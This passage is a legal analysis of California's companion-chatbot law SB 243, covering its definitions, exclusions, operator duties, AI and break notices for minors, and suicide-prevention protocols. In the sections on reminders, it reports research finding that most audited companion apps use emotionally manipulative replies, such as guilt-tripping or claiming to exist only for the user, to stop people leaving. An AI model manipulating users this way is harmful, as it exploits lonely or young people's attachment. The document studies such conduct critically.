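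The law does not specify how many users' social needs a chatbot must be able to meet to be covered. It refers to "a user's social needs", and some people will become attached to almost any program that replies to them. A court would probably want more evidence than one unusual attachment before deciding that the law covers a chatbot.

### The dispute over general assistants

ZwillGen concluded in a 2025 note that the definition presumably covers most general-purpose language models. In its view, a system probably qualifies if a user can prompt it to show human-like qualities and it can hold a conversation of more than one turn. An article in the National Law Review lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies facing legal and operational challenges under SB 243.

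In July 2025, while the bill was still in the Assembly, committee staff also read it as covering general-purpose models. They called including these models "essential" because people can form intense and potentially harmful attachments to them too. TechNet's coalition read the definition the same way and objected for that reason. Legislators could have exempted general assistants as a class when they expanded the exclusions on 4 September, but they did not.

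Other readers are more cautious. Perkins Coie describes companion chatbots as a narrower category within conversational AI but warns that the line "may not always be clear". The Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose tools and asks, for example, whether repeated conversations with a customer would count as "sustained". Eichen and Leong of ZwillGen wrote in September 2026 that the definition is likely to capture "some" general-purpose chatbots, whereas their firm's earlier note had said most. The difference is probably due largely to their insistence that a chatbot must have memory to be covered.

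The Assembly's floor analysis from September 2025 contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which it describes as explicitly marketed as companion chatbots. Someone arguing that the law does not cover a general assistant could cite that passage, but the law's definition does not mention marketing, and the analysis refers readers to the earlier committee report for the full argument.

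Staff returned to the question in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. They wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", noting that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. They also quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that ChatGPT could "act like a friend". Because the analysis dates from 2026, it is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025, but it is better evidence of what they meant in Adam's Law, which uses the same definition.

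A general assistant may also include a product that is much easier to classify than the assistant itself. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points to a companion mode in xAI's Grok that offers paying subscribers animated characters, one of them sexualised. That mode almost certainly meets the definition, whether or not Grok's ordinary assistant does.

The broad reading fits the text better, at least for assistants that remember earlier sessions, but the industry has not formally accepted it. The committee's July 2025 list of supporters and opponents includes trade associations representing the industry but no individual AI company. TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its complaint about the definition is the closest thing to an admission that their assistants qualify. But TechNet's lobbying does not bind its members, who could argue the opposite in court. Compliance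 would not show that a company accepts the broad reading either, because it might follow the rules only as a precaution.

### The three exclusions

An exclusion matters only for a product that would otherwise meet the law's main definition of a companion chatbot. If a product does not meet that definition, the law does not cover it, even if no exclusion applies.

The first exclusion covers a bot that people use "only" for certain kinds of work: customer service, business operations, internal research, technical help, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The last phrase probably describes tools that summarise or analyse documents. Unlike the main definition, which depends on what a bot can do, this exclusion depends on how people use it. The word "only" makes it hard for a general assistant to qualify, because people use the same assistant to summarise reports and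 to talk about their evening.

VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025), three lawyers at Crowell & Moring, discussed an imaginary hotel concierge bot in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*. The bot books rooms, chats in a friendly way, remembers repeat guests and asks about earlier stays, partly so that guests will keep talking and spend more. Its main use is customer service, but the lawyers doubted that this was its only use. They had similar concerns about shopping assistants that remember preferences, bank bots that help customers manage stress, and "study buddy" bots that encourage students.

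Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* goes further, saying that the law will regulate customer service bots that remember preferences or earlier conversations. That seems too broad, since the customer service exclusion doesn't depend on whether a bot has memory. A hotel's concierge bot that remembers that a guest likes a quiet room is still providing customer service. If it starts asking how the guest is coping with a divorce, the hotel will find it harder to argue that the bot is used only for customer service.

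It is also unclear whether the operator's intended use counts or customers' actual use. A lonely guest might confide in a hotel's concierge bot even though the hotel never intended this. If one such conversation were enough to lose the exclusion, hardly any bot with open-ended replies could rely on it. A court would more plausibly look at what the operator offers the bot for and how customers regularly use it. VonCannon and colleagues suggest limiting what a bot can do or documenting that its primary purpose is customer service. Limiting the bot is safer, because a bot whose primary purpose is customer service may also have other purposes.

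New York's law gives companies more control than SB 243 does over whether their chatbots are covered. According to Davis Polk, it exempts chatbots "designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so coverage depends partly on the maker's plans and advertising. The California Broadband & Video Association, a trade group, prefers New York's definition. In April 2026 it opposed AB 1988, a bill on chatbots and users in crisis, because the bill used SB 243's definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026).

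The second exclusion covers a bot that is a feature of a video game, provided that it replies only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects. Studios may find it difficult to show that a character built on a language model "cannot" do these things, because such a model can talk about nearly anything unless developers restrict it, and restrictions sometimes fail. A character in a game about depression could fall outside the exclusion even if it talked only about the game, because it could still discuss mental health.

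The statute also defines a video game as a game on an "electronic amusement device" that has its own monitor or connects to a television or computer monitor. Phone games presumably qualify, since a phone has a processor and a screen, but the text does not mention them.

The third exclusion covers a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice command interface and acts as a voice-activated assistant. Two conditions apply: the device must not keep up a relationship from one session to the next, and its replies must not be likely to stir users' emotions. Bass, Berry & Sims left out these two conditions when it told clients that the law does not cover digital assistants and home management devices. A speaker that chats about the user's day and remembers the conversation the next day would not qualify for the exclusion. Read literally, the condition on emotional responses would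 also disqualify a speaker that tells good jokes, so courts will probably look for something closer to attachment or distress.

### Seven products under the test

The results below depend on how each product works as well as on its type.

| Product | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romance app with a lasting partner character | Meets every part of the definition, and no exclusion fits | Clear: covered |
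| General assistant with memory | Can act as a friend on request and recall earlier sessions; people use it for more than productivity | Arguable: probably covered |
| The same assistant without memory | Can comfort a user within a session but may be unable to sustain a relationship | Arguable: could go either way |
| Bank's service bot that handles accounts and payments | Customers use it only for customer service | Clear: not covered |
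| Game character that runs on a language model | The exclusion applies only if the character cannot discuss the listed subjects or hold unrelated conversations | Arguable |
| Smart speaker that plays music and sets timers | Carries out commands without building a relationship or stirring emotion | Clear: not covered |
| Talking toy that chats freely and remembers the child | Can act as a friend, and is neither a video game nor a virtual assistant | Clear: covered |

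Whether the law covers an assistant without memory depends on whether the user has turned memory off or the product never had it. If the user has turned it off, the system can still sustain relationships, and the definition concerns what the system can do. If the product never had memory, the company has a much better argument that the law doesn't cover it. Even then, a user may be able to continue yesterday's conversation with the old messages still in the model's input, which could look to the user very much like a relationship that continues from day to day.

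Small changes could also alter the clear cases. If a bank's chatbot began coaching customers through money worries, it would move closer to the wellness bots that VonCannon and colleagues describe. If the speaker's maker replaced its command software with a language model that remembers conversations, the speaker would probably lose the exclusion. A toy that plays 20 recorded phrases falls outside the law, even if a child becomes attached to it, because its replies are not adaptive.

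### Who counts as an operator

An operator is a "person" who makes a companion chatbot platform "available to a user in the state". A companion chatbot platform is one that lets users engage with companion chatbots. Gunderson Dettmer notes that SB 243 does not define "person", but that the word generally covers both individuals and legal entities in California law. The definition of operator sets no minimum revenue, staff or number of users, so a student who releases a companion app has the same basic duties as OpenAI. Unlike Adam's Law, it has no general exemption for colleges or employers, although the first exclusion covers many workplace tools.

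The operator does not have to be based in California. The law firm O'Melveny describes the law as binding anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a California user. The statute goes by users' location rather than their residence, so it includes a tourist in Los Angeles and arguably leaves out a Californian on holiday in Spain. A developer in Texas or Singapore that admits users in California meets the definition of an operator, and the text does not require the developer to know where those users are. Enforcing the law against a foreign company may still be difficult, because a court also needs authority over the company.

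Many companion apps run on a model that another company supplies. Gunderson Dettmer advises that the business offering such an app is the operator and cannot pass its legal duties on to the supplier. Bass, Berry & Sims agrees that the law binds businesses that deploy chatbots as well as those that develop them, and recommends contracts that require suppliers to help with compliance and monitoring. The parties can agree in such a contract on who pays when something goes wrong, but the business offering the app would remain responsible to users.

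It is less certain whether the supplier is also an operator. The supplier sells a business access to its model, and the business makes a platform available to the public. On the most natural reading, only the business is an operator. But the definition does not limit a platform to one operator, and an injured user might argue that both companies made the platform available. A supplier that also runs its own chatbot app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can be an operator of that app.

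The reference to a platform also helps people who write characters for services such as Character.AI, because they make a character available but the company provides the platform. Adam's Law omits the word "platform" and defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available, so from 2027 it could be less clear whether these writers are operators.

App stores raise a similar problem because, in everyday language, they make the companion apps they distribute available. But SB 243's duties, such as maintaining a self-harm protocol and counting crisis referrals, suit a company that controls the conversations. A store can remove an app, but it does not normally see the conversations or issue referrals. This suggests that legislators did not have app stores in mind, although the definition does not expressly exclude them. Google's alleged help in developing Character.AI, which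 Garcia challenged under older law, raises a different question, because helping to build an app is not the same as offering it to users.

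## AI notices, three-hour reminders and duties toward known minors

SB 243 can require an operator to show a user up to four messages besides any crisis referral. Three of them disclose that the chatbot is software, but to different people at different times. All four requirements have applied since 1 January 2026, but Adam's Law deletes section 22602(c), which requires the two messages for known minors.

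### Which users receive which notice

| Section | Who receives it | When | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22602(a) | Any user | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| 22602(c)(1) | Known minors | In every case | The user is interacting with AI |
| 22602(c)(2) | Known minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
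| 22604 | Every user | No set time | Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors |

The general notice depends on an objective test of what a reasonable person would believe. If a man becomes convinced that his companion is a real woman, but a reasonable person using the same app would not, the operator owes him no notice under section 22602(a). An app that clearly advertises its characters as AI can therefore often omit the notice. Omitting it is riskier when a character insists that it is human. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a follow-up bill, quotes a complaint by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, about products whose makers train them to claim they are human.

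Section 22602(a) does not specify how often the notice must be given. One clear message at sign-up is arguably enough, unless the chatbot's later behaviour would still mislead someone who had read it.

An operator must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, even when that is obvious. It must also provide the three-hour reminder "by default", which normally means that someone can change the setting. An app could perhaps let a parent turn the reminder off. The text does not rule out letting the child turn it off, although the rule would then achieve very little.

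New York's three-hour reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University. California requires no statement about feelings.

The warning required by section 22604 must appear on the app, the website or whatever else people use to reach the chatbot, so a line in a separate legal document probably isn't enough. The warning is directed at users, so a parent who never opens the app may never see it. Operators also don't have to explain which minors should avoid the chatbot, or why.

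### The rule on sexual content and what it leaves out

For users known to be minors, section 22602(c)(3) requires operators to take reasonable measures against two kinds of output: "visual material of sexually explicit conduct", and direct statements that the minor ought to take part in such conduct. SB 243 takes its definition of that conduct from the federal law on child sexual abuse images. The definition covers real or simulated sexual acts and the lascivious display of genitals, so many suggestive pictures fall outside it.

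Written role-play is the largest gap in the rule. A chatbot can take part in an explicit story with a 14-year-old without producing a picture or telling the child to do anything. If a character in the story propositions the child's character, a family could argue that the chatbot was directly addressing the child. The operator would reply that one fictional character was talking to another. The word "visual" also leaves out sexual audio, which matters for apps with voice calls. The rule doesn't cover romantic talk without sexual conduct either.

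Some children use chatbots for written sexual role-play. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people in the United States typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The data came from Aura, an app parents install to monitor a child's phone or tablet. The researchers grouped everything one child typed into one app on one day, and used a language model, with human review, to sort 42,355 of these app-days by theme. Sexual role-play appeared on 15% of them and romantic role-play on 8%. Both were relatively more common among younger users. Children also typed more on days with sexual role-play than on days with most other themes.

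The 15% is a share of days, not of children. The typical child in the study used an AI app on only four days, but one did so on 247, so a few heavy users strongly influence the result. The researchers could not see the chatbots' replies, and families that pay for monitoring software may differ from others. Still, section 22602(c)(3) would not cover a purely written exchange of this kind, even if the operator knew the child's exact age.

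The rule also requires only "reasonable measures", so one explicit image does not prove a violation if the operator had sensible safeguards. Padilla's SB 300 proposed to remove those words and extend the rule beyond visual material. TechNet and its allies objected that a single failure could then make a careful company liable.

### When an operator knows that a user is a minor

Every duty in section 22602(c) applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, but the statute does not define "knows". Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which means being aware of a fact, from constructive knowledge, which means that a person should have been aware of it from the available signs. Legislators who want to include constructive knowledge usually write "knows or should have known", but section 22602(c) does not use that phrase.

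Even people who follow the law closely have confused the two standards. SB 300 proposed to put the word "actual" before "knowledge". The Assembly's staff called this a clarification, while the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 300* (2026), described it as a change to the threshold that expanded protection. The California pediatricians praised the bill for creating a constructive knowledge standard, although its text set an actual knowledge standard. The Assembly staff's description fits the existing wording best.

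A birth date entered at sign-up is the simplest evidence that an operator knows a user is a minor. An identity document or a parent's message to customer support could also prove it. Another California law treats certain age signals from app stores and operating systems as actual knowledge, even if a developer ignores them. Perkins Coie advises operators to assess the information they already hold about their users.

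It is harder to tell whether an operator knows a user is a minor when the evidence comes from a conversation. If a user types "I'm 13", the operator's software processes the message, but perhaps no employee reads it. A court could decide that a company knows what its software processes, especially if the same software already scans messages for signs of self-harm. It could instead require proof that an employee or a system had actually identified the user as a minor. Age-prediction systems raise a similar problem, because an estimate that someone is probably 16 is not certain. In other areas of law, courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, but section 22602 gives no guidance on that.

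The main criticism of this standard is that it gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. An operator that asks for birth dates takes on extra duties toward every child who answers honestly, while one that doesn't ask may owe its young users only what it owes adults. The pediatricians argued in 2026 that operators should not avoid responsibility "simply because they lack direct confirmation of a user's age". Asking may not help much, though, since children can lie. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, found that the platform's weak enforcement made it easy to sign up with a false age.

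The argument against checking every user's age concerns privacy, and it is stronger for companion chatbots than for most products. To identify every minor, an operator has to check everyone, so an adult might have to upload a passport or a face scan before talking about a failing marriage. The company or a contractor could then hold proof of identity alongside some of the most intimate records a person creates, and a leak could expose both.

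A rule based on what operators should have known would avoid some of this, because operators could act on signs of age they already have without demanding documents. It would also encourage them to search private conversations for such signs. That seems less intrusive than checking everyone's identity, at least where an operator already scans the same messages for suicide risk, but many adults would still object.

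### A 13-year-old who gives a false birth date

Suppose a 13-year-old in California joins a companion app in March 2026 with a birth date that makes her 19, and the operator has no other information about her. She should still see the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and the self-harm protocol covers her as it does any other user. But the law doesn't require the operator to give her the automatic AI disclosure, the three-hour reminder to take a break or the protection from sexual content.

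In April she mentions her eighth-grade science teacher several times. Most adults reading those messages would guess she is about 13. Under a constructive knowledge standard, that might well be enough to show that the operator should have known she was a minor. Under SB 243, the operator can answer that its records show a 19-year-old and that nobody had concluded otherwise.

In May she tells the chatbot her real age. Her family then has a better argument that the operator knew she was a minor, but the operator could say that people invent ages in role-play and that no employee saw the message. That defence would be much weaker if the software had labelled her account as a child's in response.

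In June her father writes to customer support, identifies the account and gives her true age. The operator then very probably knows she is a minor, and it can no longer rely on the birth date she entered. All the duties in section 22602(c) now apply to her account. They do not apply retroactively to March, although the family could still bring claims under older law about what happened before the email.

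The false date therefore only delays her protection. Parents who closely monitor their children's apps can end that delay quickly, but a child whose parents don't know about the app may wait indefinitely for it.

### Experiments on telling people that a chatbot is AI

The notices are based on the idea that people will respond differently to a chatbot if they know, or remember, that it is software. This is plausible for someone the chatbot has fooled, but recent evidence casts doubt on it for people who already know it is software.

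In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting data) with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each participant chatted briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent card saying the content was AI-generated, and a banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including what to argue for and to hide its aim of persuading them.

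The conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, so the label made no meaningful difference. The label also did not make people feel noticeably colder toward the chatbot. Telling people about the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

The likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI without the label. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. Participants in the labelled group did notice the label, since 97.8% of them recalled it correctly.

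The participants were adults who discussed policy for a few minutes, so the result may not carry over exactly to teenagers who confide in a companion for months. But it supports California's decision to require the general notice only where a reasonable person would be misled, because showing it to everyone would mostly have told people what they already knew. The experiment also suggests a different kind of notice, which SB 243 does not require. A companion app might have to disclose, for example, that the company earns more when people keep talking, or that the company has instructed the character to discourage them from leaving. The experiment did not test such a notice on companion apps, but it would at least give many users new information.

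How a chatbot talks throughout a conversation may matter more than a separate notice. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two short conversations about a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, said it cared and promised to be there at any time. In the other, it gave similar advice but said that AI has no feelings and spoke more neutrally.

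On a scale from 1 to 5, the children rated the friendly chatbot 4.03 for being human-like and 3.62 for emotional closeness, compared with 3.30 and 2.83 for the neutral one. They also trusted the friendly chatbot somewhat more and rated it more helpful, though the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. So a chatbot that is open about having no feelings can seem less close without clearly seeming less helpful.

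However, the two versions differed in tone as well as in the statement about feelings, so the experiment can't show the effect of the statement alone. The children also read somebody else's conversation instead of having their own. Of those who expressed a preference, 66.8% chose the friendly style, 13.8% chose the neutral one and the rest liked both equally. The children who chose the friendly style reported more stress and anxiety on average than those who chose the neutral one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. The children whom legislators worry about most may therefore be the least willing to use a more neutral chatbot.

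SB 243 regulates the notice but barely regulates how the chatbot otherwise talks to users. An app could display a compliant reminder and have the character declare its love a minute later. Ellison similarly wrote, in the 2025 report that the Assembly committee quoted, that companies design these products to seem human even though they contain reminders that the chatbots are not real.

### The argument that reminders can make matters worse

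Repeated reminders could harm some of the people they are supposed to protect, according to a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

They cite studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became attached to them despite knowing they were not human. If attachment doesn't depend on believing that a chatbot is human, reminding users that it isn't won't prevent attachment. They also think a reminder might strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder could therefore encourage a teenager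 to reveal more and become more attached.

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) offers some support. It found that people's deep disclosures to AI were associated both with seeing it as non-human and with feeling that it followed their way of thinking. But the data can't show which came first, since people who had already revealed a lot may have decided afterwards that the AI understood them. The paper presents its explanation as exploratory.

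The researchers also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users get real comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not a person. Telling a lonely user at a bad moment that their only confidant isn't human may, as Laestadius put it, "backfire by making them feel even more alone". The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to be with the chatbot. They base this partly on accounts of young people who died, which cannot show that a reminder caused or would have caused harm.

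Some evidence suggests that seeing a chatbot as human-like sometimes goes along with benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Among those who used it, people who saw it as more human-like said it had more influence on how they dealt with other people. This doesn't prove that seeing it as human-like helped them, because people who wanted more social contact were also more likely to see it that way.

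But the critics do not fully answer one argument for reminders. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research finding that some people who depend emotionally on Replika feel that it has needs and emotions they must look after. A person who feels guilty about leaving a chatbot alone might be relieved to hear that it can't feel lonely. New York's wording about emotion addresses this belief directly, while California's statement that the chatbot is not human addresses it only by implication.

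There is no good evidence that not-human reminders prevent attachment, and the evidence that they cause harm is indirect. The critics want research on the wording and timing of reminders, and do not reject all of them. They think a reminder is riskier during an emotionally intense conversation than during a light one. SB 243 allows at most three hours between reminders, so operators may send one earlier, at a calmer point, but may not delay it past three hours even if a known minor is in distress.

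### Break reminders and the three-hour interval

A suggestion to take a break has a different purpose from a statement that the chatbot is AI. It could work even for someone who already knows that, by interrupting a habit. The closest evidence comes from other apps. In a seven-day study of Android users in the United States and Britain, *Can't Stop* (2026) compared the screen-time reminders that short-video platforms already use with interventions that build up gradually, and measured how long people took to stop scrolling.

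Participants already knew the standard reminders, while the gradual interventions were new to them, so novelty may account for part of any difference between the two. The paper argues for reminders that adapt as people get used to them. A regular user might learn to dismiss a message that appears in the same words every three hours. SB 243 allows operators to vary the message but does not require them to do so, or to measure whether anyone takes the break.

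Unlike a video feed, a companion chatbot can also work against the reminder by objecting when the user tries to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotionally manipulative replies when people said goodbye. The replies increased engagement in an experiment with a general sample of users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested such replies on people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. Some replies complained that the user was leaving already, and others claimed that the chatbot existed only for the user or described it grabbing the user's arm.

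Section 22602(c)(2) does not prohibit a chatbot character from begging a 15-year-old to stay after the operator reminds her to take a break. The reward ban that legislators deleted in September 2025 might have covered such replies, because it also addressed encouraging more use.

Few minors may ever see the reminder, also. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, measured AI use on the devices of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025, again with data from Aura. About a third had used an AI app. These users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, and the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, still just under three hours.

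These figures probably understate how long some children spend with companion chatbots. For most apps, the researchers counted only active typing, so they missed much of the time children spent reading replies. Most children who used AI chose ChatGPT, perhaps often for homework, and far fewer used companion apps. The averages also obscure long days, such as those of one child who averaged more than four and three-quarter hours on weekend days.

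People use companion apps for longer. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has said that its users chat for an average of 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* cites co-founder Noam Shazeer's estimate of about two hours, and reports of teenagers using the app for up to seven hours a day. The averages come from the company and include adults. But SB 243 would not require a reminder even for a minor who chatted for two hours without stopping.

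These numbers are all daily totals, but the law counts "continuing" interactions without defining the word. Researchers who measure sessions have to choose how long a gap ends one. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a language-model platform, started a new session after 30 minutes without activity and checked its results with limits of 60 and 90 minutes. With either longer limit, a more relationship-oriented persona increased total session time by about 11%.

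An operator that adopted the 30-minute limit could restart the three-hour clock after every pause that long. A teenager who chatted from four to six, stopped for dinner and chatted from seven to nine would then spend four hours with the app and never see the reminder. An operator that added up the day's use would show the reminder at eight. The statute's wording fits restarting the clock at least as well as adding up the day's use, although adding up the use would better serve the statute's purpose.

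A shorter interval would reach many more children but interrupt them more often, and nobody has established which interval works best. Companies can set stricter limits themselves. Character.AI capped users under 18 at two hours a day as it phased out their access, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Teenagers would have reached that cap an hour before SB 243 required the first reminder.

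## Suicide and self-harm protocols and the annual reports

The self-harm protocol in section 22602(b) protects users of every age, not only known minors. It is the only duty in SB 243 that is a condition of running the service, because an operator without a protocol must not let its companion chatbots engage with users. Section 22603 requires yearly reports to the state.

### What the protocol must do and what it can leave out

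Under the law, the protocol must aim to prevent a chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life), suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses any of these, the protocol must refer them to crisis services; general advice to talk to someone is not enough. The operator must also publish "details" of the protocol on its website, but the law does not specify what those details must include.

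The rule on content is worded broadly enough to cover a chatbot that explains the end of *Romeo and Juliet* or helps a widow write about her husband's suicide. Legislators almost certainly did not want to stop either, and a court would probably limit the rule to content that encourages or assists self-harm. A cautious operator might still make its chatbot avoid the subject, which could be bad for users at risk. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to help someone in a suicidal crisis, tells them to ask directly about suicide.

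SB 243 does not require operators to take many of the steps a crisis service would, such as judging how serious the danger is, pausing the conversation, asking an employee to read it or calling emergency services. Operators also do not have to alert parents under SB 243; that requirement comes only with Adam's Law. If a user declines the hotline and does not express suicidal thoughts again, the law does not require a second referral. No state office approves the protocol before the chatbot goes online.

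It is also unclear when a failure breaks the law. Operators must maintain a protocol, so one with a sound protocol could argue that a single missed referral is not a violation. That argument would be weaker if the software regularly failed to refer people, because a protocol that is posted online but not carried out does not notify anyone.

Assembly Bill 1988, which the legislature considered in April 2026, would have gone much further. It defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that, in context, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The bill would have required a chatbot to respond to one such statement with a warning and contact details for the national 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. After another within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do, according to the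 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the bill's sponsor, argued that timely human intervention can reduce the risk within minutes. The pause is harder to defend if the moderator takes hours, since a person in crisis would be without their chosen confidant in the meantime. The committee's analysis mentions no deadline for the review.

### How operators detect suicidal thoughts

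Before issuing a referral, an operator has to detect that a user needs one. Many operators use a classifier, a program that reads a message and estimates how likely it is to belong to a category such as suicidal thoughts. If the estimate passes the operator's chosen threshold, the app displays a referral. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but produces more false alarms. A classifier can use context, so it handles figures of speech better than a list of forbidden words, which would flag a message about a comedian who "died on stage".

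A referral displayed by ordinary software appears even if the chatbot is playing a character who would never mention a hotline. The referral doesn't change the chatbot's own reply, so companies also train the language model to recognise distress and respond safely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. On a test of 1,000 critical conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's requirements in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI wrote both the test and the requirements, so these figures are better evidence that the model improved than that it is safe.

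An app can also pass a conversation to a different model, which is called routing. OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. It also has people review some dangerous conversations from teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent's, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). SB 243 doesn't require routing or human review.

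Detection is least reliable when people speak indirectly. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a test in which a user mentioned having wondered about death lately. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. A counsellor would probably have asked what the person meant.

Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

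*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 test conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, offers some independent support. Models scored 74.2% on single-message tasks and 68.5% on multi-message tasks. The researchers could not explain the gap because the clinicians' labels for individual turns were too inconsistent.

A classifier that checks each message separately should not weaken in this way, but it can miss a danger that becomes clear only over several messages or days. OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, which are notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when the system should create these notes and how long it should use them. The notes should help with a user who mentions a loss on Monday and says goodbye on Thursday. But they also store inferences about the user's mental health, which Hanson sees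 as conflicting with data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep no more personal information than it needs.

### Protocols that operators have published

The published protocols are short and differ most in what happens to the conversation after the software detects a problem. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on training and on automated detection in its consumer app. When the system detects possible suicidal thoughts, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's region, supplied by the company ThroughLine. Claude continues the conversation supportively and encourages the user to contact other people.

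Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers Pi, a chatbot with a single personality, and is dated ten days before SB 243 took effect. Pi acknowledges the user's distress and gives local helplines through ThroughLine. It interrupts conversations that could encourage self-harm and may pause the chat. The company also runs its own safety tests on its models.

CHAI's *Safety Center* describes a stricter approach for an app with many user-made characters. The system scans every user message, and if it finds self-harm content, it withholds the reply or substitutes a safer one. A user who expresses an intent to self-harm also receives a notice about crisis services.

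| | Claude | Pi | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems in the consumer app | Detection of self-harm and suicide content, with no method given | Scan of every user message |
| Referral | Banner with regional helplines | Pi gives local helplines | Notice about crisis services |
| Conversation | Continues with supportive replies | May stop for a while | Reply withheld or replaced |
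| Minimum age | 18 | 18 | 18, with age checks |

SB 243 allows all of these approaches. Withholding a reply is the surest way to prevent a harmful one, but silence could feel like rejection to someone who has just revealed suicidal thoughts. Anthropic defends continuing the conversation by citing evidence that people in crisis need to feel heard and less isolated. Continuing helps only if the replies stay safe, which is harder to ensure in a long conversation.

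None of the three protocols gives the share of suicidal users that the software detects, the rate of false alarms or the threshold for a referral, so a parent couldn't use them to tell which chatbot is safest. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, similarly complained that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. It wants common guidance for all companies.

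The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1988 described SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer multiple chatbots. Inflection still published a protocol for Pi and cited the California law. The committee's reading could also exempt Replika, where each user has just one companion, although the Assembly's 2025 analysis named Replika as a typical companion product. The plural "chatbots" in the definition seems a weak reason to leave such a large gap in the law's coverage.

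On role-play sites, a user who writes a suicidal character may not be describing their own feelings. But some people may find it easier to talk about their despair through a character, so ignoring anything that looks like fiction would be risky. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* allows characters to struggle with suicidal thoughts in a serious story but bans content that encourages, romanticises or gives instructions for suicide. The site publishes its SB 243 protocol separately. Anthropic also shows its banner for fiction centred on suicide and when someone asks how to help a friend in distress.

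### How chatbots respond to simulated users

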